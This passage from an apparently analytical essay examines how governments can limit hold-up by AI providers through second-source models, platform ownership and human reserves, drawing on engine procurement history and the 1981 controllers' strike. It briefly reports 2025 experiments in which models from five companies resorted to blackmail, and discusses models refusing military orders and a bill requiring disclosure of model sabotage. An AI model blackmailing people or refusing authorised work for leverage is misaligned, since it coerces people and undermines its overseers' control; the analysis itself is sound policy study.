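General Electric had lost every recent contest for fighter engines and wanted to get back into the market. It spent at least $20 million of its own money adapting a bomber engine, and in 1979 the Air Force gave it a $79.7 million contract to develop the adapted engine, partly to put pressure on Pratt & Whitney. The Air Force eventually spent $330 million developing the engine, compared with the $1.5 billion it would have expected to spend on an entirely new design.

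Pratt & Whitney lobbied Congress to cut off the money, but this mostly increased the Air Force's support for its rival. (An armed provider could respond with something more harmful than lobbying.) In December 1982, as the formal competition approached, Pratt & Whitney offered warranties that it had refused a few years earlier. The Air Force held the competition anyway. In February 1984 it gave General Electric three quarters of the first year's engines and Pratt & Whitney the rest, and it could change the shares every year.

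Camm compares the old engine with the two that came out of the contest:

| | Old F100 | General Electric's F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the hottest parts (cycles of use) | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |

Pratt & Whitney's engine improved almost as much as its rival's, so the Air Force would have gained a lot even if it had never bought a General Electric engine. These figures date from 1986, when both engines were just entering service.

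The competition also saved money. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports that over the first four years, the cost of buying the engines was nearly 30 percent below the Air Force's baseline estimate, and their whole-life cost was about 21 percent below it. But these figures depend on how accurate the estimate was, and the Air Force was also lucky. In 1981 President Reagan revived the canceled B-1 bomber, whose engine shared many parts with the F110. This and an order for a related tanker engine cut the F110's production cost by about a quarter.

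The first squadron with General Electric engines formed in late 1986, more than seven years after the 1979 contract. A second supplier that took that long would not help a government already in a dispute. The threat of a second supplier worked faster, since Pratt & Whitney made its better offer after less than four years.

### When a second source costs more than it saves

The Pentagon later considered a second engine for the F-35. GAO estimated in 2007 that it would add $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, or 7 to 8 percent, to a program that would otherwise cost $53.4 billion. To break even, competition would have to cut costs by more than that, 10.3 to 12.3 percent, because the government would pay most of the added cost early and collect the savings over decades. Splitting production equally between the companies was the more expensive option, since each would build fewer engines and learn more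 slowly how to build them cheaply.

GAO thought savings of that size were reasonable to expect, given the results with the F-16. But the Pentagon's own cost analysts put the break-even point at 25 percent, and the Institute for Defense Analyses put it at 40 percent of the purchase cost, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009). The Pentagon ended the program in 2011. It had concluded that the likely savings did not justify spending another $2.9 billion, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011).

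Two theoretical papers from 1987, one by James Anton and Dennis Yao and the other by Joel Demski, David Sappington and Pablo Spiller, explain why a second source can be worth paying for even if it never gets the work. In both models, the supplier knows its own costs better than the government does and can exaggerate them. Suppose the supplier's true cost is 80 but it can plausibly claim 100. If another company could do the job for 90, the supplier can charge no more than 90, and the government saves 10 without switching. But if keeping the other company ready costs 15, the government loses 5 overall.

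Data on missiles suggest that both outcomes occur. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000) studied 14 missile systems with an average of 12.5 years of production. Splitting production between two companies produced no apparent savings for simple missiles. For the average complex missile, it lowered unit costs, but only by the seventh year of the arrangement. One possible explanation is that companies have little reason to bid low when they know each other's costs and expect to share the order anyway, and they know less about each other's costs when the technology is complicated.

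Other studies conflict. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found that all four missile programs it examined lost money, and *Competition in Defense Acquisition* says that early studies with weak methods reported dramatic savings while better ones found added net costs. Part of the disagreement may come from how governments choose which programs to split between two suppliers. In *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, Lyon (2006) found that governments split programs more often after the first supplier had quality problems. After correcting for this, he found a second source reduced costs significantly.

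Keeping a second supplier should cost the government less for AI models than for missiles. Commercial customers already pay several companies to develop competing models, and a company does not need a large military order to learn how to run its model cheaply. The government would mainly pay for testing the second model, connecting it to military systems and keeping it up to date.

### Why the kind of division matters

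Price studies leave out much of a second source's effect on a government's bargaining position. The Shapley value, which bases each party's share on its average contribution, can be used to estimate that effect.

Hart and Moore illustrate the reasoning with a yacht. A chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100, and a tycoon would value the resulting meals at 240. They also need a skipper, but plenty are available. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to reach a deal only with him and gets half of the 240. That 120 exceeds the cost of training, so the chef learns the cuisine. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both men's agreement and gets only a third, or 80, so he does not learn it. The skipper is equally easy to replace either way, and he gains leverage only by owning the yacht, which the others need.

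Suppose a government could use two forces, A and B. The table lists every order in which the government, A and B could join, and shows whose arrival makes defense possible in each order.

| Order of joining | If either force is enough | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Government, A, B | A | B |
| Government, B, A | B | A |
| A, government, B | Government | B |
| B, government, A | Government | A |
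| A, B, government | Government | Government |
| B, A, government | Government | Government |

If either force is enough, A and B each complete the deal in one of the six orders in which the parties could join, so together they get a third of the value, which is $74 million in the worked example. If both are necessary, they get two thirds, or $148 million. A single force would get half, or $111 million. These concessions are the same as for the people who held credentials.

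Buying from two companies can therefore cut the total concession by a third if their models are interchangeable, or raise it by a third if both are essential, compared with relying on a single force. For example, if a military uses one company's model to plan operations and another's to fly the drones, either company can stop the force. The difference grows with more companies. Five companies with interchangeable models would together get a sixth of the value, or $37 million, while five whose models each do an essential part of the work would get five sixths, or $185 million.

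If two interchangeable models always refuse together, they count as one force and get half, or $111 million. If they refuse together half the time, they would get an average of (74 + 111)/2 = $92.5 million.

Price competition would limit concessions much more than the Shapley value suggests. Under the Shapley value, interchangeable forces still get something, because each would be valuable if it joined early. But if the government asks two identical companies for bids and needs only one, each has a reason to undercut the other until neither gets more than normal pay. The Air Force used a similar method when it made the engine companies bid for shares of each year's order. A government that discovers during a war that its model will not follow orders may have no time for an auction, so the Shapley figures may be the safer guide.

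### What a substitute model needs

A good commercial model is not yet a second source. To replace another model quickly, it must meet five conditions.

- The military has to have approved it for the right networks. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that other models would follow soon. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports. All three have approval there for sensitive unclassified work, but classified work needs further approval.
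- It has to fit the surrounding systems. General Electric's engine was at first the wrong shape for the F-15, and the company had to rearrange parts on the outside to make it fit.
- It has to be current. A model that the military approved two years ago and never updated may know nothing about the enemy's latest weapons.
- Someone has to have tested it on the actual task, since a model that writes good intelligence summaries may be bad at directing air defenses.
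- It has to run without the first company's help. On the F-35, Pratt & Whitney was responsible for the exhaust nozzles, lift fan and other common parts, whichever company's engine the aircraft used. A second AI model could similarly depend on the first company's software for giving it tools or checking its work.

A second company that supplies the same AI model is a weaker safeguard than a second model. In the 1980s the Navy hired Pratt & Whitney to build the F404 engine from General Electric's design. Officials told GAO that this made the companies somewhat more responsive but created no competition between designs. Similarly, running one AI model in two companies' data centers would protect the government if one data center shut down, but not if the model refused an order.

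A substitute that meets all five conditions could greatly reduce the replacement loss. Suppose that it cuts the replacement time in the worked example from 24 months to 3, raises the stopgap share from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the switching cost from $30 million to $10 million. The loss is then

L = 10 + 0.5 × 10 × 3 = $25 million,

down from $222 million. The shorter replacement time does most of this, since it would cut the loss to $54 million by itself. In a war that raises the monthly value of protection from $10 million to $50 million, L would be $85 million instead of $990 million.

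In the original example, an equal split gave the provider $90 million. When L is only 25, a provider that would lose $42 million if the relationship ended could not get anything extra. If the government expects one dispute every five years, it could therefore spend up to $18 million a year keeping the substitute ready before this cost more than the concession it prevented.

These figures hold only if the substitute works when the government needs it. If there is a 30 percent chance that it fails for the same reason as the first model, and a full replacement then takes the original 24 months, the expected loss rises from $25 million to $84.1 million (0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 222).

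### Whether different models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to see how often they make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

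Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the employers had chosen independently. A military that relied on several models to detect threats could have the same problem, because the models would be more likely to miss the same threats than if their errors were independent.

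Recent models have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not reliably identify it.

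Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether it helps to combine models from different families, such as those of different developers. They studied how often two models both accept the same false statement. If the models do this individually at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of shared error is

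p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 20 percent of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false statement 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average they found within model families by one method, this rises to about 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, the average across families, would reduce it only to about 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to about 4.2 percent.

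The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Shared error fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. The study covered 15 models with public weights, so its results may not apply to the best commercial models. Still, it suggests a government should choose a second model for its accuracy on the task rather than simply because another company made it.

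Comparing models two at a time can also understate the danger that all of them fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds some open-ended mathematics and programming problems that none of them solved. Correlations between pairs underestimated how often every model failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Almost every multiple-choice question had at least one model that could answer it, but military planning is much more like the open-ended problems.

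None of this research measured refusals, which matter more for hold-up than mistakes do. If several models make the same mistake, a force is left badly defended, but nobody can use the mistake to demand concessions. Models could refuse the same tasks more often than they make the same mistakes if companies train them to follow similar rules, or less often if companies set different limits.

The blackmail experiments of 2025 are more direct evidence. Models from five companies resorted to blackmail in most runs, so buying from a different company would not have helped much in that scenario. But Anthropic later trained its models not to do this, so models can also come to respond less similarly to a threat. A government would need to test its first and second models in the same simulated disputes and count how often both refuse.

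### Shared suppliers and shared terms

Companies are less likely than their models to refuse together, because each gains business when a rival leaves. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for the Pentagon's Maven project after thousands of employees protested. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. In May 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits, eight companies agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

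The May agreements are good evidence that competition can defeat one company's terms, but weaker evidence that it can defeat a demand every company would like to make, such as higher prices or protection from lawsuits. Lyon's research on missiles suggests that suppliers who each expect a share of the work may stop competing hard, even without an explicit agreement. Employees and customers could also push several companies toward the same limits at once.

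The eight companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several are better known for chips or cloud computing than for leading AI models, so the Pentagon has fewer than eight independent substitutes. It also reduced its choice by excluding Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models.

Two models from rival companies may still depend on the same supplier. If both run in one company's data centers, that company can stop both. A shortage of one manufacturer's chips could also delay the next version of each. GAO raised a similar concern about the F-35, whose Pratt & Whitney engine was derived from the F-22's. Without a second source, almost the whole American fighter fleet could come to depend on similar engine cores from one company.

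### When the leverage moves to the platform

Palantir's software connects Maven's AI models to intelligence data and to users. When the Pentagon replaced Claude on Maven, it kept Palantir's platform. The government can therefore change models freely and still need Palantir's consent to use any of them on Maven.

The table uses the Shapley value to show how this changes the concessions, again assuming that a stoppage would cost the government $222 million and the suppliers nothing.

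| Arrangement | Platform owner ($ million) | Model companies together ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate platform owner, one model | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Separate platform owner, two interchangeable models | 92.5 | 37 | 129.5 |
| Separate platform owner, models that compete on price | 111 | 0 | 111 |
| Government owns the platform, two interchangeable models | – | 74 | 74 |

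Adding a second model halves what the model companies get, from 74 to 37, but the government keeps only half the saving and the platform owner gets the rest. Even if price competition leaves the model companies with nothing extra, the platform owner alone can get as much as a single provider that owned everything. The government gains more by owning the platform.

This calculation describes Palantir's bargaining power and is not evidence that Palantir has used it. A shared platform can also make models easier to exchange, which is an important advantage. The Pentagon moved Maven off Claude months before it finished moving its other classified work, and having one system to adapt may have helped.

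The dependence is growing, however. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army said this would bring discounts and speed up purchases. Even if it does, it may leave more of the Army's data, working habits and trained staff tied to one company's software. A government could limit this dependence by securing the right to copy its data, settings and records of past use in a form that another platform can read.

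### What current policy covers

The Pentagon has bought AI from several companies since the start. In 2025 it signed contracts with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. After ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, an official told Vincent that the department would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock." Three models on one platform give users a choice, but this does not show that any of them could take over another's work at short notice. ChatGPT, for example, was added with basic functions for documents and planning, and officials said more features would come later.

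Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, tells federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one AI vendor. Their contracts should let them move data and models elsewhere, require the vendor to pass on knowledge, and make prices clear. But the memorandum exempts AI in national security systems, where hold-up could do the most harm. The Pentagon can still choose to write similar terms into contracts for these systems.

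In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, along with any sabotage, evasion of safeguards or unprompted actions by the models. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

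These disclosures would help officials identify who could disable or alter a model, and whether two models have similar faults. But they concern security and would not by themselves give the Pentagon a way to switch models. *Back to the Future?*, a paper on second sourcing by Letts, McGinn and Beutel, recommends securing data rights as early as possible, using open designs that accept parts from different suppliers, and putting resilience ahead of immediate savings.

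It would also be useful for a military to practice switching regularly, by giving some of its live work to the second model for a week every few months. It would learn how long the switch takes, what stops working, and whether switching requires help from the company being replaced.

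## Whether human reserves would limit concessions

Rival AI models might all refuse the same order, and rival AI companies might all want the same concession, but a government could still turn to a human reserve of people trained to take over tasks that an AI-operated force normally performs. Reservists can start work on the first day, which raises the stopgap share, s. They can also shorten the replacement time, T, because some can teach and the rest form a core that the government can expand.

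In the worked example, raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the replacement loss, L, from $222 million to $150 million. If the reserve also halves the 24-month replacement time, L falls to 30 + 0.5 × 10 × 12 = $90 million. If the replacement is another AI model rather than a new human force, experienced reservists could save time by testing it and spotting bad plans.

Reservists who are teaching can't also fill in, though. Suppose a fifth of them become instructors during the dispute, which lowers s from 0.5 to 0.44. If that cuts the replacement time from 24 months to 18, L is 30 + 0.56 × 10 × 18 = $131 million, less than the $150 million without instructors. But if it saves less than about two and a half months, the government would do better to keep all the reservists filling in.

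### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

The best-measured case of a human reserve comes from civil aviation. On August 3, 1981, nearly 12,300 air traffic controllers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went on strike. Their union, PATCO, had sought a shorter working week and higher pay. A history by MMAC, the FAA's aeronautical center in Oklahoma City, puts the initial cost of these demands at more than $700 million a year. The government had offered about $40 million.

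The strike was illegal, and President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return or lose their jobs. About 875 went back. The government dismissed about 11,400, which cut the number of controllers from about 16,375 to about 4,200, according to the FAA.

About 3,000 supervisors began directing traffic, and the armed forces eventually lent about 800 controllers. Donald Devine, Reagan's personnel chief, told Aspen Public Radio (2021), "We had to steal them from the military controllers." The FAA also reduced controllers' workload by making airlines cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports and barring small private aircraft from flying on instruments. Medical and military flights had priority.

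With these measures, the system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the NTSB, the federal agency that examines air accidents. The NTSB found that the FAA had not compromised its basic procedures.

The remaining 4,200 controllers were 26 percent of the original number. If they could have handled 26 percent of the traffic by themselves, the strike removed the other 74 percent, and the emergency measures restored 49 to 57 percentage points of it. The stopgap share, s, was therefore about 0.66 to 0.77. This estimate is crude because it counts the longer hours that the remaining controllers worked as part of the reserve's contribution, and it leaves out private flights, which faced the harshest limits.

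Rebuilding the workforce took far longer. The number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400 and had recovered only to about 8,300 by September 1985, according to *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), testimony by a GAO official. Before the strike, a controller needed four to five years to qualify fully. The government waived some requirements and roughly halved that time, but about half of the recruits failed or dropped out.

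In October 1991 the FAA was still about 700 controllers short of its goal of 18,300, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991). Broach's *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (1998) dates the end of the recovery to mid-1992, after the government had tested more than 400,000 applicants.

The strikers nevertheless won none of their demands, and the union lost its right to represent controllers. A partial reserve was enough to defeat them, even though replacing them was slow and costly. Service recovered much sooner than staffing, and the FAA lifted its last special traffic limits in December 1983, 28 months after the strike began. The replacement time for calculating L was therefore closer to two years than to eleven.

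Other advantages besides the reserve helped the government win. It had the law on its side, and it moved to seize the union's $3.5 million strike fund. Before the strike, it also had more staff than it thought it needed. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz note in *More Than a Labor Dispute* that everyone involved expected other federal employees to make similar demands if the controllers succeeded, which gave the government a reason to hold out even at a high cost.

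Some of the harm appeared only later. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) reports that the Flight Safety Foundation, which had evaluated the system soon after the strike, concluded in 1986 that the system was no longer as safe as before the strike. By then, far fewer experienced controllers were handling record levels of traffic. At five facilities around New York, supervisors were still spending almost 40 percent of their time directing aircraft, and most of them told GAO that this interfered with supervising.

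An armed force would be harder to replace temporarily than air traffic controllers. The FAA could spread flights over the day until its reserve could manage them, but an enemy chooses when to attack and may attack because the defender is short of people. The FAA could also borrow controllers from the military. A military that has lost its own AI systems has no larger organization at home to borrow from, so it would have to prepare its reserve in advance.

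### How quickly unused skills fade

The supervisors and military controllers of 1981 already worked in air traffic control, whereas reservists in an AI-operated force might go months without doing the job they are supposed to take over. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines results from 457 research reports to estimate how quickly people forget skills that involve some physical movement. Without practice, people lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, and about 13 months when they measured speed.

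If the reserve's contribution declined at the same rate as accuracy, s would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 in 6.5 months and to about 0.3 within a year. At 0.3, L is 30 + 0.7 × 10 × 24 = $198 million. The reserve would then reduce L by only $24 million instead of $72 million, even though its list would have the same number of people.

Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) found this pattern in a review of 53 articles, and *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) shows how it can affect airline pilots. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, turning off different automatic systems in turn.

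The pilots could still read their instruments and steer reasonably well by hand, although only two of them ever practiced with both the autopilot and the steering guidance turned off. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognizing failed instruments. None of them practiced the older method of navigation in regular flying.

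*Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach, concluded that automation also erodes fine control of the aircraft. Physical skills may therefore fade more than the smaller study suggests. For a military reserve, the loss of mental skills may matter more, because planning and coordination are among the first tasks that an AI-operated force would take over from people. A reservist might remember how to drive a truck or fire a gun but be unable to follow a battle without the AI system's map.

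Casner and colleagues found that whether pilots keep their skills while supervising an autopilot depends on whether they pay attention, and the same may be true of people supervising an AI. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew with the least automation. Those whose minds wandered more during automated flight also tended to do worse on the mental tasks.

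Evidence about AI itself comes mostly from medicine, and it is mixed. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are camera inspections of the bowel. Their hospitals had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before the hospitals introduced it and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

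The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. It points out that the study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI system. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before the period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers designed the trial to detect changes of about five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller loss.

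The doctors in both countries also kept doing the rest of the procedure themselves. Reservists who hand over a whole task to AI would get much less practice, so general research on unused skills is probably a better guide to how fast they would forget.

### A skill the US Navy gave up

The US Navy abandoned one reserve skill and then tried to restore it. For more than a century, officers at the Naval Academy learned to find their position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant. After satellite navigation arrived, the academy cut its required course in 1998, and the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015).

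Officials later worried that a cyberattack could disable the satellite system. "There's no backup," an instructor told the newspaper. Training resumed for ships' navigators in 2011 and for the academy's students in 2015.

The new lessons restored only part of the skill. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, describes three classroom hours within a larger navigation course, with some practical exposure for nearly 600 students on summer cruises. Ocean Navigator says the course does not teach the main work of a celestial navigator. KPBS's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) reports that when an instructor asked a class of 20 in 2016 who had ever found their position from the stars, two students hesitantly raised their hands.

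The Navy could build on existing teaching materials because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his. Another source of expertise, a private foundation for celestial navigators, had already closed in 2002 after its older members died. Even a few active instructors can therefore save a government a lot of time, but they are too few to raise s by much.

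A skilled navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, which is good enough to cross an ocean but not to guide a weapon. Satellite navigation is accurate to within feet. The value of a human stopgap therefore depends on how precise and how fast the work has to be.

### How large a reserve to keep

A government should add units to its reserve until the next one costs as much as the concessions the government expects it to prevent. Suppose each unit costs $8 million over five years, including regular exercises, and the government expects one dispute in that time. The first unit takes over the tasks people can do best, so each later unit adds less to s. With an equal split, the provider's concession is (L − 42)/2, as before.

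| Reserve units | s | Concession ($ million) | Prevented by the last unit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 90.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.32 | 75.6 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 63.6 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 54.0 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 46.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 42.0 | 4.8 |

The government should keep three units. They cost $24 million and prevent $36 million of concessions, while a fourth would cost $8 million and prevent only $7.2 million. If the government expected two disputes in five years, each unit would prevent twice as much and all five units would be worth having. The same would be true if it expected a single dispute at the start of a six-month war, because the protection at stake would be worth twice as much.

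Canceling exercises to save money may leave a reserve that is not worth having. If skills faded until each unit added only a third as much to s, the first unit would prevent $4.8 million of concessions, which is less than the unit's cost even if canceling the exercises reduced that to $5 million.

This calculation counts only the concessions. A reserve is also useful if the AI systems break down or an enemy disables them, and it keeps some people in the force who could refuse an illegal order. A government that values these benefits should keep more than three units.

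### Whether people can stand in for AI in combat

These figures hold only if people can do a useful part of the AI's work, which may stop being true once enemies also have AI-operated forces. If human defenders are too slow to matter against such an enemy, s approaches zero however much the government spends on them.

Air defense is the clearest example. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 50 kilometers in about 30 seconds. A crew that needs ten seconds to assess each target and assign a weapon can deal with three missiles in that time. An enemy that used AI to make 30 missiles arrive together would overwhelm the crew, while a defending AI system could assign weapons to all of them at once.

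Speed matters less in some other tasks, as the following rough judgments suggest:

| Task | What people could do without AI | Likely stopgap share against an AI-operated enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Air defense | Engage a few targets at a time | Near zero in a large attack |
| Cyber defense | Disconnect networks and restore backups, but not keep pace with many simultaneous intrusions | Low |
| Logistics | Plan routes and deliver supplies, more slowly and with more waste | Moderate to high |
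| Guarding sites | Check visitors, patrol and stop intruders on foot | High against people, low against drones |
| Holding territory | Occupy buildings, run checkpoints and deal with residents | Moderate, if something protects them from the air |

The tasks also depend on one another. Suppose that air and cyber defense make up half the value of protection, and that reservists could supply 5 percent of that half and 75 percent of the other. The overall stopgap share would then be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.40. But if drones can attack supply convoys and guard posts because air defense has failed, the reservists might achieve only a third as much in the other tasks. The share would drop to 0.15, less than the fifth that other means cover in the original example.

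A reserve might therefore work well in peacetime but fail in a war, when a provider can demand the most. If neither reservists nor allies could replace any of the lost protection in a war lasting the full 24 months, L would be 30 + 50 × 24 = $1.23 billion.

The objection is strong for air and cyber defense, but it assumes that people would have to work without any automation. The US Army's Patriot air defense system and the US Navy's Aegis system could engage targets automatically long before today's AI models existed. Reservists with older software of this kind might do much better than the crew in the missile example, if the software does not depend on the AI provider and someone keeps it up to date. They would still be at a disadvantage against an enemy that changes its tactics faster than programmers can rewrite the software.

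The rule for the size of a reserve applies to each task separately. For tasks where people can add almost nothing to s, the right number of reservists is close to zero, and a second AI model would give the government more protection. People can add a lot in other tasks, such as logistics, and there they have an advantage over a second model because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first. How much of a force's work falls into each group is uncertain, because no two countries have yet fought a long war against each other with AI-operated forces.

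### Untested reserves and demands from reservists

A reserve that works may still fail to prevent a dispute if the provider does not believe in it. The FAA had a plan for a strike in 1981, but many controllers were certain that the airlines could not operate without them. "I thought Reagan was bluffing," one of them said, according to Butterworth and colleagues. The plan defeated the strike but did not deter it, and the misunderstanding hurt both sides.

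In the worked example, a provider that thinks s is 0.2 will expect a concession of $90 million, but a government that knows s is 0.5 will offer no more than about $54 million. The provider may then stop work because it wrongly thinks the government is bluffing.

Exercises can correct such a mistake if the provider sees the results. A military could switch off the AI at one base for a week, let reservists take over and measure how much of the normal work they complete. If they do badly, however, the exercise would reveal that the government is more dependent on the AI than it claimed. The government could hide this for a while by keeping the results secret, but a provider might then assume that any reserve whose results it has never seen is weak. The exercises would also have to include the hardest tasks, because handling deliveries well for a week is little evidence that reservists could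 run air defense.

The reservists can make demands too, because once the government has dismissed its AI provider, it depends on them until the replacement is ready. In the example, they raise s from 0.2 to 0.5, so losing them would cost the government 0.3 × 10 × 24 = $72 million. If they would lose nothing by leaving, an equal split gives them $36 million, which is as much as the reserve was supposed to save.

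An AI provider that foresees this can ask for more from the start. Dismissing the provider would cost the government $186 million (150 + 36) instead of $150 million, so an equal split would give the provider $72 million instead of $54 million. The reserve would still help the government, but only half as much.

Governments can reduce this danger by agreeing on wartime pay in advance and by dividing the reserve into units that can cover for one another. A legal duty to serve would also help, though the law did not stop the controllers from striking. Reservists with secure civilian jobs to return to may need the money less, but they also lose less by walking out.

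The workers who replaced the striking controllers soon had interests of their own. GAO asked them and the colleagues who had stayed at work about rehiring some of the strikers, and more than 60 percent were opposed. The government could have overruled them, but it needed their cooperation to keep aircraft moving. In 1987 the controllers formed a new union, which promised never to support an illegal strike and pressed the government to hire more people and modernize the equipment.
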